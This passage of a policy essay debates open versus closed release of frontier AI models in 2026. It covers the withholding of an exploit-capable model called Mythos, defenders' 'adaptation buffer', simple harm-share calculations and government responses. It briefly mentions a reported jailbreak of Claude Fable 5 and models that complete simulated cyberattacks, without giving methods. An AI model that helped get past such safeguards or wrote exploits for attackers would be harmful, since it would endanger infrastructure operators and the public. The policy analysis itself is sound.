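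But a developer can reduce a by closing loopholes and banning accounts, whereas nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the White House responded to a reported jailbreak by barring all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it took Fable and Mythos offline, according to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). In early 2025, Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, yet anyone could still download the weights, as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out.

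Closed access also lowers the contribution of an open release for law-abiding users, probably by more. A company that wants help with ordinary programming can buy nearly all of a closed model's ability, so a is close to 1 for that company. The months of access that an open release adds therefore go disproportionately to people closed services turn away. These include criminals, but also security researchers whose legitimate questions set off the filters, customers in countries the developer does not serve, and people who cannot pay.

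### What defenders can do with a few months

Even a wait of four or five months may be long enough for defenders to prepare. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they can train the operators of power grids and water systems, build the newest models into security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment.

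Toner thinks that trying to keep a fixed capability out of circulation for good would be futile and invasive, since the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. In her analogy, a world where bomb-makers needed less and less uranium would eventually have to police anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also makes the comparison, noting that control of nuclear weapons was partly enforceable because they depend on enriched uranium. But Toner supports the current practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. She also wants developers to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, which would give more warning before those capabilities become openly available.

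Delaying a release by a few months can prevent most of the harm it would do. Suppose that defenders learn of a new capability today and close the openings at a steady pace over six months, so the harm attackers can do each month falls linearly to zero. A release today lets attackers do as much harm as three months at the full rate. If a rival would otherwise have published an equivalent five months later, attackers would have had only the last month, when the defences were nearly complete. The early release is therefore responsible for 97% of the harm.

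If the defenders need three years instead of six months, the same release causes a smaller share of the harm, about 26%, because attackers would have had two and a half years of weak defences anyway. The absolute harm from the early release is larger, at about 4.7 months' worth instead of 2.9. "Others will release it anyway" is therefore a weaker argument in software security, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, than in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

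Both calculations assume that defenders use the time. Toner warns that they may not have enough of it if AI advances very quickly, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so governments should put more effort into reducing the harm from a given amount of spread.

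### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview turned the argument into a dispute over national policy. Partners in its Project Glasswing programme, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, did receive the model. On 1 May, after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that "Mythos is not magic". He predicted that every frontier model, including China's, would have the same abilities in about six months, according to Lokmat Times' *AI is changing cyber offense and defense*.

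Sacks's prediction was roughly right about the speed. On 14 August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, an open model with much of Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, though the evidence does not show that it was equal. By then Anthropic's partners had had about four months to find and repair flaws, so the restriction could still have been worthwhile, depending on how much they fixed rather than how long the lead lasted.

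The order that took Fable and Mythos offline gave opponents of restriction their best example. A day later, on 13 June, Zhipu released GLM-5.2. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts it within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price, and argues that fear of open models is ceding ground to China. CAISI, by contrast, estimated from its tests that GLM-5.2 was four to six months behind. GLM-5.2 was therefore a good substitute for ordinary customers who had lost access to Fable, but a poor one for attackers who wanted Mythos's hacking ability.

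People who agreed that open models would soon catch up drew different conclusions. The Stimson Center expected an open equivalent of Mythos within a year and wanted the government to focus on patching and strengthening infrastructure, though it accepted that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, thought the expected six-month lag would give defenders useful time. It objected that some of the world's largest companies got access first, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for it. It also proposed legal obligations for websites that distribute model weights.

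In July the argument moved from Mythos to open models in general. Kimi K3's release prompted dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, to sign Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release, but argue that closed models can also fail or be breached, that defenders need access to comparable models, and that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Lambert had similarly argued in Interconnects in April that if the United States stopped building the best open models, another country would build them instead.

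That claim depends on which builders publish. Suppose that seven American and five Chinese developers could build a model, and each has a 2% monthly chance of publishing it. A ban on American open releases would lengthen the average wait from 4.6 months to 10.4. If the Chinese developers each have a 4% chance and the Americans 0.5%, the ban would lengthen the wait only from 4.7 months to 5.4. The second set of rates looks closer to the present, since the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. The signatories therefore have a good case that an American ban would achieve little, though at the same rates a change of policy in China would have a large effect.

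Anthropic did not sign the letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban, and pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He supported tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, which would both reduce the number of builders outside American control and so lengthen the wait for an open equivalent. He also called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and acknowledged that the tests would need to be global and include China. He doubted the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where building a defence can take years.

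The White House chose a narrower form of testing. Its August framework asks American developers of the most capable closed models to submit them voluntarily before release, and exempts American open-weight models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal). The exemption does little harm while open models trail closed ones the government has already examined, because testers would mostly find abilities they had already seen. It would do much more harm if an American developer published an open model more capable than any closed one, because nobody could withdraw that model and no rival would be about to publish its equal.
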